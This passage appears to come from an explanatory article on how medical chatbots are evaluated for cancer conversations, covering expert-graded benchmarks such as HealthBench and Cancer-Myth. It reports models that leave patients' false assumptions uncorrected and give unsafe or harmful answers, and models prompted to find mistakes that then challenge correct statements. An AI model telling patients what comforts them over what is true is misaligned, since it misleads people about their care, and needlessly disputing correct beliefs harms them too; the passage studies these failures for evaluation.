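Developers can also have experts judge the answers. Pan and colleagues use HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria that physicians designed. Such a criterion can reward an answer for making clear that treatment will not cure the patient, whether or not she wants to hear it. Oncologists get very little feedback like this, because colleagues rarely grade their conversations with patients. Dr Lind's scores come from people who could not tell what he had left out.

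Expert grading works only if the experts grade the behaviour that matters. GPT-4 Turbo got the best overall marks from three cancer doctors but corrected fewer than one in six of the false assumptions in *Cancer-Myth*. Training on more medical data is not a complete solution either. In *Large Language Models for Cancer Communication*, Saha, Churchill and colleagues (2025) compared small, freely available models and found that those specialised in medicine tended to give more potentially harmful answers about breast and cervical cancer than general ones.

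Instructing a model to look for mistakes can also make it object to correct statements. The later version of *Cancer-Myth* added 150 questions that physicians confirmed contain no false assumption. These are needed because a model that challenges everything would score well on the original set but be useless to patients who are right. For example, a model should not warn a woman with melanoma about false hope when she says that immunotherapy might cure her.

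Outside the companies that make commercial chatbots, little is known about how far instructions and expert graders offset people's preference for comfort. Jiang and colleagues could not inspect the instructions, filters or training behind any of the five products they tested, so they could only guess why one gave four times as many unsafe answers as another.
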